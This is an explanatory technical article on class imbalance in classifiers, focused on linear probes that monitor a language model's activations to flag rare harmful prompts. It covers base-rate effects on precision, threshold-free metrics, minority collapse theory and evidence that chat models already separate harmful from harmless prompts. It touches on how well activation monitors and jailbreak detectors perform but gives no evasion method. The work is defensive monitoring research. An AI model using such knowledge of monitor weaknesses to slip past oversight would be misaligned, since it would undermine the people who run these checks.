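# Class imbalance in classifiers on latent representations, and the generation of synthetic minority examples

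## What is a rare class in a latent space, and how is its detection measured?

A classification problem has class imbalance when one class has far fewer examples than another. Researchers in statistics and machine learning have long studied it, with standard cases in medical screening, fraud and network intrusion. The small class is usually the one that people want to find, but a learning procedure that minimises total errors can misclassify most of that class while adding few errors to the total. Developers of large language models now face this problem when they train small classifiers on the models' internal vectors to detect harmful inputs, because they tend to have thousands of harmless examples and very few harmful ones. One response is to generate more harmful examples, either as texts or directly as vectors.

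### A probe on a language model

A company that runs a chat assistant may want to catch prompts that ask for help with a cyberattack. The assistant's language model splits each prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers for each token at every layer. Each list is a latent representation of the input, which researchers mostly call an "activation" when discussing language models. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries, so it is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A rare class in this latent space is a set of points of which the developer has seen only a few.

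A detector must give each prompt a single score, but a prompt of fifty tokens yields fifty vectors per layer. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) uses only the last token's vector at the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses a middle layer. Its simplest detector scores every token and averages the scores, which is equivalent to scoring the average vector. The paper's findings informed the detectors that Google now runs on Gemini.

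A probe is a small classifier trained on such vectors while the weights of the large model stay fixed. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear version as a tool for studying the inside of a network. Probes are appealing as monitors because they need little extra computation. The language model already computes the activations in order to answer, so the only added work is running the probe.

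The linear probe of the running case is a logistic regression. It has one weight for each entry of the vector, collected in w, and a constant b. For an input with vector x it computes

z = w·x + b

that is, it multiplies each entry by its weight, adds up the products and adds b. The sigmoid function then turns z into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z of 0 gives a p of 0.5, a z of 3 gives about 0.95, and a z of −3 gives about 0.05. The probe flags the prompt if p exceeds a threshold. The vector w is a direction in the latent space, and the threshold sets a flat boundary perpendicular to it. Raising the threshold moves this boundary along w without turning it.

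Training searches for the w and b that minimise the cross-entropy loss, which adds up −log p for each harmful example and −log(1 − p) for each harmless one. Most recipes also add a penalty on large weights. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) has a typical set-up, with last-token vectors, a penalty on the squared weights, and two data sets of 400 and 600 social media posts. The penalty matters because the probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers. With, say, 1,760 training examples, some flat boundary will almost always fit every label, including wrong ones, so a perfect score on the training set doesn't show that the probe will work on new examples.

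### Three shortages under one name

"Imbalance" can refer to the data from which the large model learned its representation. If some kinds of harmful request were very rare in that data, their vectors may lie scattered among those of harmless prompts, in which case no choice of w will separate them. The vectors themselves then have to change, either by training the large model further or by using another model or layer.

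More often, "rare" describes the probe's training set. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) deliberately study this situation in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. In one experiment, the probe learns to recognise spam from only one to ten spam emails and 1,750 legitimate ones. Spam is the minority class here, and its examples are the positives. With ten spam emails, the imbalance ratio, which is the number of majority examples divided by the number of minority examples, is 175.

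That ratio is different from the shortage of positives. Deleting 1,740 of the legitimate emails would reduce the ratio to 1 but leave the developer with the same ten positives. A dataset of 10,000 spam emails and 1.75 million legitimate ones has a ratio of 175 but no shortage. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, a survey of the field by Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), lists a lack of minority examples as a difficulty separate from the ratio, alongside class overlap (regions of the space where both classes occur). Class weighting, which multiplies the loss on each positive by a constant, corrects the ratio but not the shortage, which requires more information about the minority class.

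Finally, the base rate is the share of positives among the inputs a detector receives in use. It depends on the traffic, so changing the training set doesn't affect it. Published figures are scarce. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contained indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contained possible signs of psychosis or mania. Signs of distress are a different target from requests for help with an attack, but these figures are probably a fair guide to what "rare" means at this scale. When the base rate is low, a developer can set a stricter threshold or add a second check after the first. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) offers another option, which is to check only at high-value decision points, where attacks make up a larger share of the inputs.

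A class can be rare in the training data without being rare in the test data. Tyagi and Heimersheim train on very unequal numbers of spam and legitimate emails but test on equal numbers of each. Their results are evidence about learning from few positives, but the test set was not designed to measure how many false alarms an operator would face per real detection.

### Counting errors at a low base rate

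Suppose the assistant receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful. This base rate of 0.01% is the same as OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania. The probe catches 90 of the 100, and its other metrics depend on how often it flags a harmless prompt (the false positive rate). The table compares the probe at two false positive rates with a detector that never flags anything.

| Measure | Definition | Never flags | 1% false positive rate | 0.1% false positive rate |
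|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | harmful and flagged | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| False negatives | harmful and missed | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| False positives | harmless and flagged | 0 | 9,999 | about 1,000 |
| Accuracy | correct decisions / all inputs | 99.99% | 99.00% | 99.90% |
| Recall | true positives / all harmful inputs | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | true positives / all flagged inputs | undefined | 0.9% | 8.3% |

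The detector that flags nothing has the best accuracy because harmless prompts outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1, so accuracy in effect measures performance on harmless prompts. The same problem occurs in real data, such as the mammography records that motivated one of the best-known oversampling methods. Intharah and colleagues recount that a decision tree reached about 97% accuracy on these records, while always predicting the majority class would have given 97.68%.

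Precision is what the person who reads the alarms experiences. At a 1% false positive rate that person opens 10,089 cases to find 90. The dependence on the base rate has an exact form, which *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives for rare events in general:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

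When positives are rare, false alarms can make up almost all of the denominator of precision. In the example, raising recall from 90% to 100% lifts precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%, while cutting the false positive rate by a factor of ten instead lifts it to 8.3%. For half of its alarms to be genuine at 90% recall, the probe could raise only 90 false alarms in almost a million harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 0.009%.

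Axelsson (1999) did this calculation for computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He assumed a site with a million log records a day, twenty of them traces of an intrusion. Even a system that detected every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false alarm rate, lowering the detection rate to 70% would reduce that share only to about 58%. He concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor, and doubted that detectors of the time could get it that low.

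Benchmark scores should therefore be reported with the base rate of the test set. Khatri and colleagues report that their probe, a small six-layer neural network, has a precision of 99.7% and a recall of 98.5% on WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts. If half the test prompts were harmful, these figures imply a false positive rate of roughly 0.3%. With the same recall and false positive rate, the probe's precision would be about 3% if one prompt in 10,000 were harmful.

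Whether 3% is tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* gives the example of phone fraud, where more false alarms may be justified if an alarm prompts a callback before a large transfer than if it blocks routine calls. It also recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates, since operators seldom know the true rate. That seems right for prompts as well.

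The false positive rate depends on which harmless inputs are tested. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), linear probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that merely sounded harmful in an independent test set. A threshold chosen on one data set also did not transfer to another. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, the false alarms came mostly from mental health advocacy, posts with content warnings and descriptions of someone else's crisis. The measured rate can be too high if the test set is deliberately difficult, because ordinary traffic contains fewer such cases, or too low if the test set consists of small talk.

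### Measures without a threshold

All the figures so far hold for one threshold. To compare probes before choosing a threshold, researchers look at the whole ranking of scores. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it, AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly drawn positive scores higher than a randomly drawn negative. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and the area under it is AUPRC. As Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) point out in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the base rate. That is 0.5 on a balanced test set and 0.0001 in the stream of a million prompts.

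McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write both areas in a form that makes the difference visible. Let t be the score of a randomly drawn positive, FPR(t) the share of negatives that score above t, and E the average over all positives. Then

AUROC = 1 − E[ FPR(t) ]

AUPRC = 1 − (share of negatives) × E[ FPR(t) / (share of all inputs that score above t) ]

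Only the lower formula contains the base rate. The upper one shows that, in the running example, even a classifier with an AUROC of 0.99 ranks the average harmful prompt below about 10,000 harmless ones. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for image analysis, includes a simulation in which a classifier has an AUROC of 0.95 on a rare class but an average precision, the usual estimate of AUPRC, of 0.32.

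Many textbooks and papers conclude from examples like this that AUPRC is the better measure under imbalance, but McDermott and colleagues dispute that. If a harmless input is ranked directly above a harmful one, swapping them raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more the higher they are. AUPRC therefore suits an operator who can tolerate few false alarms, but is a poor fit for one whose main concern is missing harmful prompts far down the ranking. In their simulations with two subgroups, in which 5% and 1% of cases were positive, selecting models by AUPRC also favoured the subgroup with more positives, in one set-up at the expense of the other subgroup. Selecting a probe for several kinds of harm by AUPRC would presumably favour the more common kinds in the same way.

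Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that precision shows what users of a detector will get, and McDermott and colleagues are right that this does not make AUPRC the proper way to choose between models. For rare harmful inputs, a third measure, recall at a fixed false positive rate, avoids much of this disagreement. One sets the threshold so that a chosen share of negatives, such as 1%, scores above it, then measures the share of positives that also do. The result does not depend on the base rate, and it describes performance in the narrow range of thresholds where a monitor can operate. Tyagi and Heimersheim report recall at a 1% false positive rate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic set the thresholds of several classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chat logs. Their final system, which includes linear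 probes of the kind described above, flagged 0.05% of production traffic, or 500 exchanges in a million. If harmful exchanges were as rare as in the worked example, at most 100 of those 500 flags could be correct.

Measuring recall at a fixed false positive rate requires many test examples of both classes. If the rate is 0.1% and the test set has 1,000 harmless prompts, the threshold depends on a single prompt. With ten harmful test prompts, recall can only change in steps of ten percentage points.

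Calibration measures whether a model's probabilities match observed frequencies. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) calls a model calibrated if its output "truthfully quantifies the predictive uncertainty", so that 30% of the inputs to which it gives a probability of 0.3 should be positive. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes the common summary figure, expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between predicted and observed frequency. A calibrated model may still fail to rank positives above negatives. A probe that returned 0.0001 for every prompt in the example would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Calibration is also easily lost when the share of positives changes. If a probe calibrated on a balanced set returns 0.99 for a prompt, the odds that the prompt is harmful are 99 to 1 on that set,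 but when only one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, the correct probability for that prompt is about 1%.

### The families of remedy

Developers with too few positives can weight the classes, move the decision threshold, or add more positives. Adding minority examples to the training set is called oversampling, and its simplest form copies existing examples. Synthetic vectors are new points in the latent space, produced for example by SMOTE (2002), which interpolates between existing minority examples, or by a generative model trained on the vectors. Synthetic texts are new harmful prompts, usually written by a language model, which the monitored model then encodes like any other input. Moving the threshold changes how many prompts the probe flags but not how it ranks them, so AUROC, AUPRC and recall at a fixed false positive rate don't change. Synthetic examples can raise these metrics only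 by changing w.

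## Why does training on imbalanced data leave rare classes poorly represented?

The probe in the running case classifies vectors that another network has already computed. In many other classifiers, a single network learns both the vectors and the classification from the same labelled examples. Image classifiers usually work this way, as does a language model fine-tuned end to end to flag harmful prompts. In these classifiers, a shortage of examples in one class affects both where that class lies in the latent space and where the boundary lies.

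The last layer of such a network is linear. It receives a latent representation h from the layers below and holds one vector w_k for each of K classes. The score of class k is w_k·h, and the softmax function turns the K scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = e^(w_k·h) / (e^(w_1·h) + … + e^(w_K·h))

With two classes, this equals the sigmoid of the probe, with w = w_1 − w_2. Training minimises the same cross-entropy loss as for the probe, but it adjusts both the classifier vectors w_k and, through the weights of the lower layers, the representations h.

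### Equal classes spread to equal angles

In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse, a pattern that appears in image classifiers when every class has the same number of examples and training continues until the loss is almost zero. The representations of each class converge towards their mean. Measured from their common centre, the class means have equal lengths and the same angle between every pair. Each classifier vector points in the direction of its class mean, and the network in effect assigns an input to the class with the nearest mean.

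The arrangement of the class means is a simplex equiangular tight frame, which has the widest angle that K vectors can all have with one another. If K vectors of length 1 have the same cosine c between every pair, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K−1)c. This cannot be negative, so c is at least −1/(K−1). At this minimum, two classes point in opposite directions, three lie 120 degrees apart, and ten have a cosine of −1/9, or about 96 degrees.

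### Why the rare classes merge

Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, asked what happens to this arrangement when the classes have unequal sizes. Nobody can solve the training problem of a deep network exactly, so they kept only the last layer and treated everything below it as a free choice. In their layer-peeled model, the optimisation may place the representation of each training example wherever it likes, within a limit on length:

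minimise (1/N) × the sum of −log p(correct class) over all N training examples

subject to: the average of |w_k|² over the classes is at most E_W, and the average of |h|², taken within each class and then over the classes, is at most E_H.

The two limits stand in for weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. Without them, lengthening the vectors could keep lowering the loss forever. Fang and colleagues proved that when classes are equal in size, every optimal solution of this model shows neural collapse.

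The analysis of the unequal case assumes K_A majority classes with n_A examples each and K_B minority classes with n_B examples each, so the imbalance ratio R is n_A/n_B. All examples of a class still end up with the same representation, so the objective reduces to one loss per class, weighted by that class's share of the training set. With five classes of 5,000 examples and five of 50, the minority classes together have about 1% of the weight.

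Suppose that two minority vectors w_a and w_b point in different directions, and we replace both with their average. The loss on a majority example depends on them only through e^(w_a·h) + e^(w_b·h). The exponential function is convex, so the replacement never increases this sum, and therefore never increases the majority loss. It also reduces the average squared length of the vectors, which leaves more of the permitted length for the majority classes. The network can no longer tell examples of a and b apart, so the loss on those examples is at least log 2. But they contribute to the total loss only in proportion to the minority's share of the data, which shrinks towards zero as R grows.

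This is the intuition behind the limit theorem of Fang and colleagues. With K_A and K_B fixed, the difference between any two minority classifier vectors tends to zero as R goes to infinity. They called this effect minority collapse. When they solved the model numerically, the vectors became identical at a finite value of R, although they did not prove this. Once the vectors are identical, the network gives all minority classes the same probability for every input.

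Xie, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Collapse Inspired Attraction-Repulsion-Balanced Loss for Imbalanced Learning*, explain the same effect through the gradient. A training step moves w_i in the direction

(sum of (1 − p_i)·h over the examples of class i) − (sum of p_i·h over all other examples)

The first sum pulls w_i towards the representations of its own class, and the second pushes it away from those of the other classes. In the example with ten classes, every p_i is about 0.1 at the start. A minority class's own examples then pull its vector with 50 × 0.9 = 45 units, while the majority examples push it with 25,000 × 0.1 = 2,500 units. All five minority vectors receive nearly the same push, so they move in nearly the same direction. The push weakens once the network assigns majority examples a low p_i, so these numbers apply only to the beginning of training.

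### Experiments on image networks

Fang and colleagues then looked for minority collapse in real networks by training versions of VGG and ResNet, two image architectures, on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, two datasets of small images with ten classes each. Three, five or seven classes kept all their training images (5,000 per class in CIFAR-10 and 6,000 in FashionMNIST), while the rest kept a fraction 1/R. As R increased, the cosine between the minority vectors rose to 1, as the model had predicted.

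However, complete collapse could require extreme ratios. In ResNet-18 with seven majority classes, the cosine reached 1 at R = 5,000 on CIFAR-10 and R = 3,000 on FashionMNIST, ratios that leave one or two images per minority class. Newer measurements also show little disturbance at moderate ratios. *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026) tested ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer, on CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 100. The cosine between representations and the classifier vectors of other classes was −0.1110, almost exactly the −1/9 of the balanced case.

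In another experiment, Fang and colleagues separated the effect of the ratio from that of the shortage of examples. They kept the minority classes at five or six pictures each and enlarged only the majority classes, raising the ratio R from 1 to 1,000. Accuracy on minority test pictures fell, in some settings to below 10%. In many of the errors, the network assigned a minority picture to a majority class. A different threshold might have corrected some of these errors, so the fall in accuracy probably overstates the damage to the representations.

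### A threshold for the collapse

Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, worked out exactly when the minority classes merge. Their model also lets the optimisation place each h freely, but it replaces the limits on length with penalties. It adds λ_W/2 times the sum of all |w_k|² and λ_H/2 times the sum of all |h|² to the average loss, plus a small penalty on the constants of the last layer. The result depends on λ = √(λ_W·λ_H), the combined strength of the penalties. With at least two majority and two minority classes, the minority classes merge if

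λ > √n_B / N

Separating merged minority classes slightly raises each minority example's score for its own class by a small amount s. This lowers the average loss by (n_B/N)·s for each class, leaving out a factor that also appears in the penalty increase. Producing s requires additions to w and h whose lengths multiply to s. The penalty counts the addition to w once but the addition to h n_B times, because every example has its own h. The smallest possible penalty increase is λ·√n_B·s. Separating the classes therefore reduces the total objective only if n_B/N exceeds λ·√n_B, or equivalently if λ is below √n_B/N.

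Hong and Ling tested the threshold with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using five classes of 500 images and five of 100. With N = 3,000, the threshold is √100/3,000 = 1/300, or about 0.0033. (One passage of the paper prints the formula as √(n_B/N), which would give 0.18, but 1/300 matches the theorem.) When they trained the network with different penalties λ, the minority predictions merged at λ = 0.0033. With three majority and seven minority classes, N is 2,200, and the merger again occurred near the predicted value of 0.0045.

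The theory also predicts that all ten classes merge once λ exceeds √n_A/N, but this prediction was less accurate. With three majority classes, the predicted threshold is 0.0102, whereas in the trained network all ten merged somewhere between 0.0086 and 0.0094. In separate tests, Hong and Ling compared the full set of average class scores with the model's solution. The relative error was about 4% on a mildly imbalanced data set with one network and about 10% on a more imbalanced set with another.

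The threshold can be rewritten as N·λ > √n_B, where N·λ measures the penalty relative to the total loss over all examples rather than the average loss. If a developer keeps N·λ constant, whether the minority classes merge depends only on how many examples they have, not on the class ratio. Hong and Ling also proved that, under this condition, the effect of a fixed ratio fades as all classes grow, though only at a rate of 1/log N. But developers usually set the penalty relative to the average loss, so adding majority examples raises N·λ and can cause a collapse even when n_B stays the same. With λ = 0.005 and five minority classes of 100 pictures each, five majority classes of only 300 pictures each were enough to cause a collapse.

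These numbers do not transfer directly to ordinary training, because Hong and Ling explicitly penalized the last-layer representations and, for these tests, switched off the usual weight decay. In a typical network, the penalty applies to the weights of all layers, and nobody knows in advance what value of λ_H that corresponds to.

Minority collapse also occurs in contrastive learning, which trains a network to place examples of the same class close together and examples of different classes far apart, without using classifier vectors. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) analyses the case of one large class and several small classes of equal size. If the large class makes up more than a certain share of the data, the optimal solution places all the small classes at a single point, directly opposite the large one.

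### Test examples that land somewhere else

In the layer-peeled model, copying every minority example R times has the same effect as collecting R times as many, so it restores the equal angles. Fang and colleagues tried this on FashionMNIST at R = 1,000. Accuracy on the minority classes rose from 20% to 57% in the best case, a VGG network with five majority classes, but only from 5.5% to 8.1% in the worst, a ResNet-18 with seven. Of the four rates tested, from 1 to 1,000, the rate of 1,000 never gave the best test accuracy, although in theory it restores the equal angles. Merged classifier vectors therefore cannot be the only problem.

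The model contains only training examples, so it cannot explain the rest. In *Identifying and Compensating for Feature Deviation in Imbalanced Deep Learning* (2020), Han-Jia Ye and colleagues examined the difference between training and test data and found that convolutional networks, then the standard image classifiers, strongly overfit the small classes. Feature deviation means that the network places new examples of a rare class outside the region occupied by that class's few training examples. A boundary that separates the training examples perfectly can therefore still misclassify the new ones.

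According to Ye, Zhan and Chao (2021), in *Procrustean Training for Imbalanced Deep Learning*, a network assigns most minority examples to the majority classes early in training. To correct these errors, it must then push their representations across the decision boundary. With only ten examples, a large network can probably do this using accidental details, such as the background of a photograph or the wording of a prompt. A new example without those details would stay on the majority side.

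*Dual Compensation Residual Networks for Class Imbalanced Learning* (2023) measured the distance between each class's mean representation in the training data and its mean in the test data. This distance was larger for classes with fewer training examples. Part of that increase is sampling error, which would appear even if the network treated training and test examples alike. The average of n random examples typically differs from the true class mean by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so the error with ten examples is typically ten times as large as with 1,000.

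The direction of the shift is better evidence, since sampling error alone favours no direction. In the same study, the test representations of small classes drifted towards large classes that resembled them, often several at once, which is the kind of shift that produces missed detections. *Efficient Augmentation for Imbalanced Deep Learning* (2022) also measures the gap between training and test representations, taken just before the last layer, and uses it as the starting point for an oversampling method called Expansive Over-Sampling.

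Small classes also have less room for such drift. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Inducing Neural Collapse in Deep Long-tailed Learning*, observed that under imbalance the centres of minority classes move closer to those of majority classes. They added two penalties to the training loss. One pulls the examples of each class towards their mean, with more weight for small classes, and the other widens the smallest angles between class means. They report better accuracy on several imbalanced benchmarks. This suggests that class positions matter for new examples too, although tighter training clusters do not guarantee that new examples will fall inside them.

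### Hidden minorities and the choice of optimizer

A data set can have balanced labels and still contain a rare group. For example, a collection of harmful prompts may include thousands about drugs and only a few about attacks on power grids. If nobody has labelled these subgroups, the developer can't give the rare one more weight or copy its examples. *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues, 2026) studies whether the choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, makes a difference in such cases.

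One study compared idealised versions of three common optimizers. SGD takes steps proportional to the gradient. AdamW rescales each entry of the gradient separately, and its idealised version, sign descent, uses only each entry's sign. Muon rescales the gradient of a whole weight matrix so that its main directions count equally.

In Lezane and colleagues' model, the total loss L is the sum of a majority part and an unknown minority part. The length of the minority part's gradient is at most ψ(|θ| + D), where θ is the network's weights, D is a constant, and ψ is roughly the minority's share of the data times the steepness of its loss. While the total gradient is longer than this bound, every step of gradient descent lowers the majority loss, whichever examples form the minority. A step can lower some minority's loss while raising the majority's only after the total gradient has shrunk below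 the bound. They call the moment when this first becomes possible the entry time.

The bound for gradient descent takes only a few steps to derive. Before the entry time, the gradient has a length of at least ψD. Gradient descent lowers the loss at a rate equal to the squared length, so at a rate of at least ψ²D². The loss cannot fall by more than the difference between its starting value and its minimum, which gives

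entry time ≤ (starting loss − minimum loss) / (ψ²D²)

Sign descent instead lowers the loss at a rate equal to the sum of the absolute entries of the gradient, so its bound contains ψ rather than ψ². If the minority becomes ten times smaller, the bound grows a hundredfold for gradient descent and tenfold for sign descent. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that sign descent is faster on any given problem. Reaching the entry time also doesn't mean the network has learned the rare group a developer cares about.

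In linear regression, Lezane and colleagues could measure the entry times directly. Their bounds suggest that the advantage of sign descent should grow roughly as 1/ψ. It grew as 1/ψ^0.90 on a superconductor data set, close to the prediction, but only as 1/ψ^0.37 on a data set of song release years.

Their experiments on neural networks compared accuracy and loss instead:

| Experiment | Hidden or rare group | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
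|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover, accuracy early in training | aspen, 1.6% of the data | 51.4% | 63.9% | – |
| Forest cover, accuracy early in training | majority | 88.3% | 91.0% | – |
| CIFAR-10, average accuracy over iterations 1–30 | cars, after removing most of them | 86.0% | 91.8% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10, average accuracy over iterations 1–30 | majority | 92.9% | 95.5% | 98.4% |
| Small GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, loss | rarest 5% of tokens | rises throughout | rises, then falls | rises, then falls |

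AdamW improved on SGD much more for the aspen than for the majority. On CIFAR-10, however, accuracy on both groups reached 99% after about 40 iterations, so the optimizer changed how soon the network learned the rare group but not whether it did. The language model result is more relevant to harmful text because the loss on rare tokens under SGD never started to fall during the experiment. Developers of large language models usually train with AdamW or similar methods, so most of them already have this advantage.

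### From ten classes to a harm detector

The theory of minority collapse assumes that the network is flexible enough to give each training example any representation, and that training continues to the optimum. Fine-tuning all the weights of a large language model may come close to meeting the first assumption, but it often stops after a few passes through the data, before reaching the optimum. The theorems on the merging of minority-class vectors also require at least two minority classes, so they do not apply to a detector that only distinguishes harmful from harmless examples, which has just one.

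With two classes, the harmful class's vector can instead shrink to zero. *Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (Dang, Tran et al., 2023) studies networks that minimise the squared difference between scores and labels. In the optimal solution, the class vectors are at right angles to each other, and their lengths depend on the class sizes. *The Exploration of Neural Collapse under Imbalanced Data* (Liu, 2024) gives formulas for any number of classes. For a last layer without added constants, these formulas imply that the squared length of a class's vector is proportional to √n − N·λ, where n is the size of the class. The vector is zero if this is negative, so the threshold is again λ = √n/N.

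√n is about 42 for 1,750 harmless examples and 3.2 for ten harmful ones, so a penalty with N·λ = 3.2 would remove the harmful vector while shortening the harmless one by about 4%. If the last layer includes constants, as it usually does, Liu's formulas give a critical value of about 4.5. Above this value, the network gives every input the same scores, which equal the two classes' shares of the training set. These results hold for squared loss, and the critical value may differ for cross-entropy loss.

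A detector with separate classes for cyberattacks, weapons and other kinds of harm could suffer from minority collapse in the original sense, but it might still detect harm. In Hong and Ling's solution, a penalty slightly above the threshold makes the minority classes indistinguishable from one another but keeps them separate from the majority. The detector would then detect a harmful prompt but not identify the kind of harm. Only a stronger penalty also makes the minority classes indistinguishable from the majority.

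Little of this applies to a probe. Training a probe doesn't change the latent representations, so it can't merge classes in the latent space or push training examples away from where new ones will fall. The choice of optimizer doesn't affect the result if training runs to convergence, because logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights has a single best solution. The sampling error remains, because ten harmful prompts give a poor estimate of where harmful prompts lie in 4,096 dimensions. Its effect depends on how far apart the language model's own training has placed harmful and harmless prompts.

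## Does a pretrained model already separate the rare class?

A chat model such as Llama-3.1-8B is trained on a lot of text about weapons, fraud and hacking, and its developers usually also train it to refuse harmful requests. Its latent representations may therefore separate harmful prompts from harmless ones before anyone trains a probe. If so, the few harmful examples in the probe's training set only have to identify the direction that separates the two.

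### Harmful prompts in chat models

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for this separation in three chat models with about seven or eight billion parameters. At each layer, they averaged the activations of harmful prompts that the model refused and, separately, those of harmless prompts that it answered. They then measured which average was closer to the activations of the model's mistakes (harmful prompts that it answered and harmless ones that it refused).

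At the last token of the user's instruction, the prompts that the model had handled wrongly mostly lay on the correct side. Harmful prompts that it had answered were still closer to the harmful average. At the last of the few fixed tokens that chat software adds after the instruction, prompts instead grouped by whether the model refused them. A probe trained at that position could learn to detect refusal and miss the harmful prompts that the model is about to answer. Zhao and colleagues also built a detector from the harmfulness representation. Across several kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get around refusal training), it performed as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a model fine-tuned to detect unsafe content.

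How well the classes separate also depends on the layer. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) measures the cosine between a prompt's last-token activation and a learned harm direction at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For harmful prompts, the cosine stays near zero up to about layer 8, rises steadily through the middle layers and reaches 0.4 or more in the late ones. For harmless prompts, it averages close to zero throughout. Models from three other families showed the same pattern.

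Some of this separation may reflect only vocabulary. In an exploratory LessWrong post that carries the forum's automated rejection notice, Maruyama and Pace examined 39 checkpoints from the training of Olmo 3 7B. They compared harmful prompts from one public collection with harmless prompts from another, using the difference between the class averages as a probe. The probe's AUROC was already about 0.9 near the start of training, when the weights were still almost random, so it must have separated the classes by their words alone. After a language model rewrote the test prompts in different vocabulary, AUROC at the early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. The finished model still scored high on the rewritten prompts, which is better evidence that it represents harm itself.

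These studies used large public collections of harmful prompts. They show that a useful direction exists, but not that ten examples are enough to find it.

### Rare cells in pretrained models

Cell biologists have the same problem with much rarer classes. A single-cell foundation model is a network pretrained on measurements of gene activity in individual cells. Researchers then fine-tune it on a smaller labelled collection to recognise cell types, some of which have only a few examples. In *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Dong and Zhong (2026) compared six training losses on three such models (scGPT, scBERT and Geneformer) and three data sets (blood cells, pancreas cells, and cells from people with multiple sclerosis). They trained every combination three times with different random seeds, for a total of 162 runs.

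One of the six losses was plain cross-entropy, and the other five modify it to favour rare classes or difficult examples. Dong and Zhong compared the losses mainly by F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. Macro-F1 averages this score over all classes with equal weight, so a class with three cells counts as much as one with thousands. A class counted as rare if it made up less than 5% of the training cells.

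| Loss | Mean rank by macro-F1 (1 is best) | Mean change in macro-F1 | AUPRC on rare classes | Recall on rare classes, multiple sclerosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced | 2.44 | +0.026 | 0.734 | 0.685 |
| LDAM | 2.56 | +0.022 | 0.690 | 0.644 |
| Weighted cross-entropy | 2.78 | +0.026 | 0.728 | 0.687 |
| Focal | 3.44 | +0.002 | 0.719 | 0.605 |
| Plain cross-entropy | 4.56 | – | 0.712 | 0.596 |
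| Logit-adjusted | 5.22 | −0.016 | 0.700 | 0.632 |

No loss was best on every dataset. Weighted cross-entropy had the highest macro-F1 on multiple sclerosis, focal loss on the blood cells and LDAM on the pancreas. LDAM was second overall by macro-F1 but last by AUPRC, so its advantage came from where it placed the class boundaries, not from ranking the cells better. Of the six losses, logit adjustment had the highest recall on rare blood cells (0.685) but the lowest precision on rare classes. The best loss improved AUPRC on rare classes by only 0.022 over plain cross-entropy.

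The gains were concentrated in the smallest classes. Dong and Zhong measured the gain for each rare class as its F1 score under the best of the six losses minus its score under plain cross-entropy. Across 19 rare classes, the gain had a correlation of −0.77 with the logarithm of the class's training size. Including four classes they had left out, on which even the best loss averaged an F1 below 0.2, weakened the correlation to −0.53. The method probably also explains some of the correlation, because the best of six noisy scores will exceed any one of them partly by chance, and scores for tiny classes tend to be the noisiest.

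Dong and Zhong conclude that the number of examples predicts the benefit of reweighting better than the imbalance ratio does. The data sets as a whole give some support to this. The largest class was 2,822 times the size of the smallest in the pancreas data and 603 times in the multiple sclerosis data, but the best loss raised macro-F1 by only about 3% on the pancreas data and by 9.9% on the multiple sclerosis data.

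Reweighting the loss could make a large difference to a single class. When Geneformer was trained with plain cross-entropy, its F1 for microglia, a type of immune cell in the brain, was 0 in all three runs. With weighted cross-entropy or the class-balanced loss, it was between 0.84 and 0.87. The problem was evidently the plain loss rather than a lack of microglia in the training set.

### Three training examples

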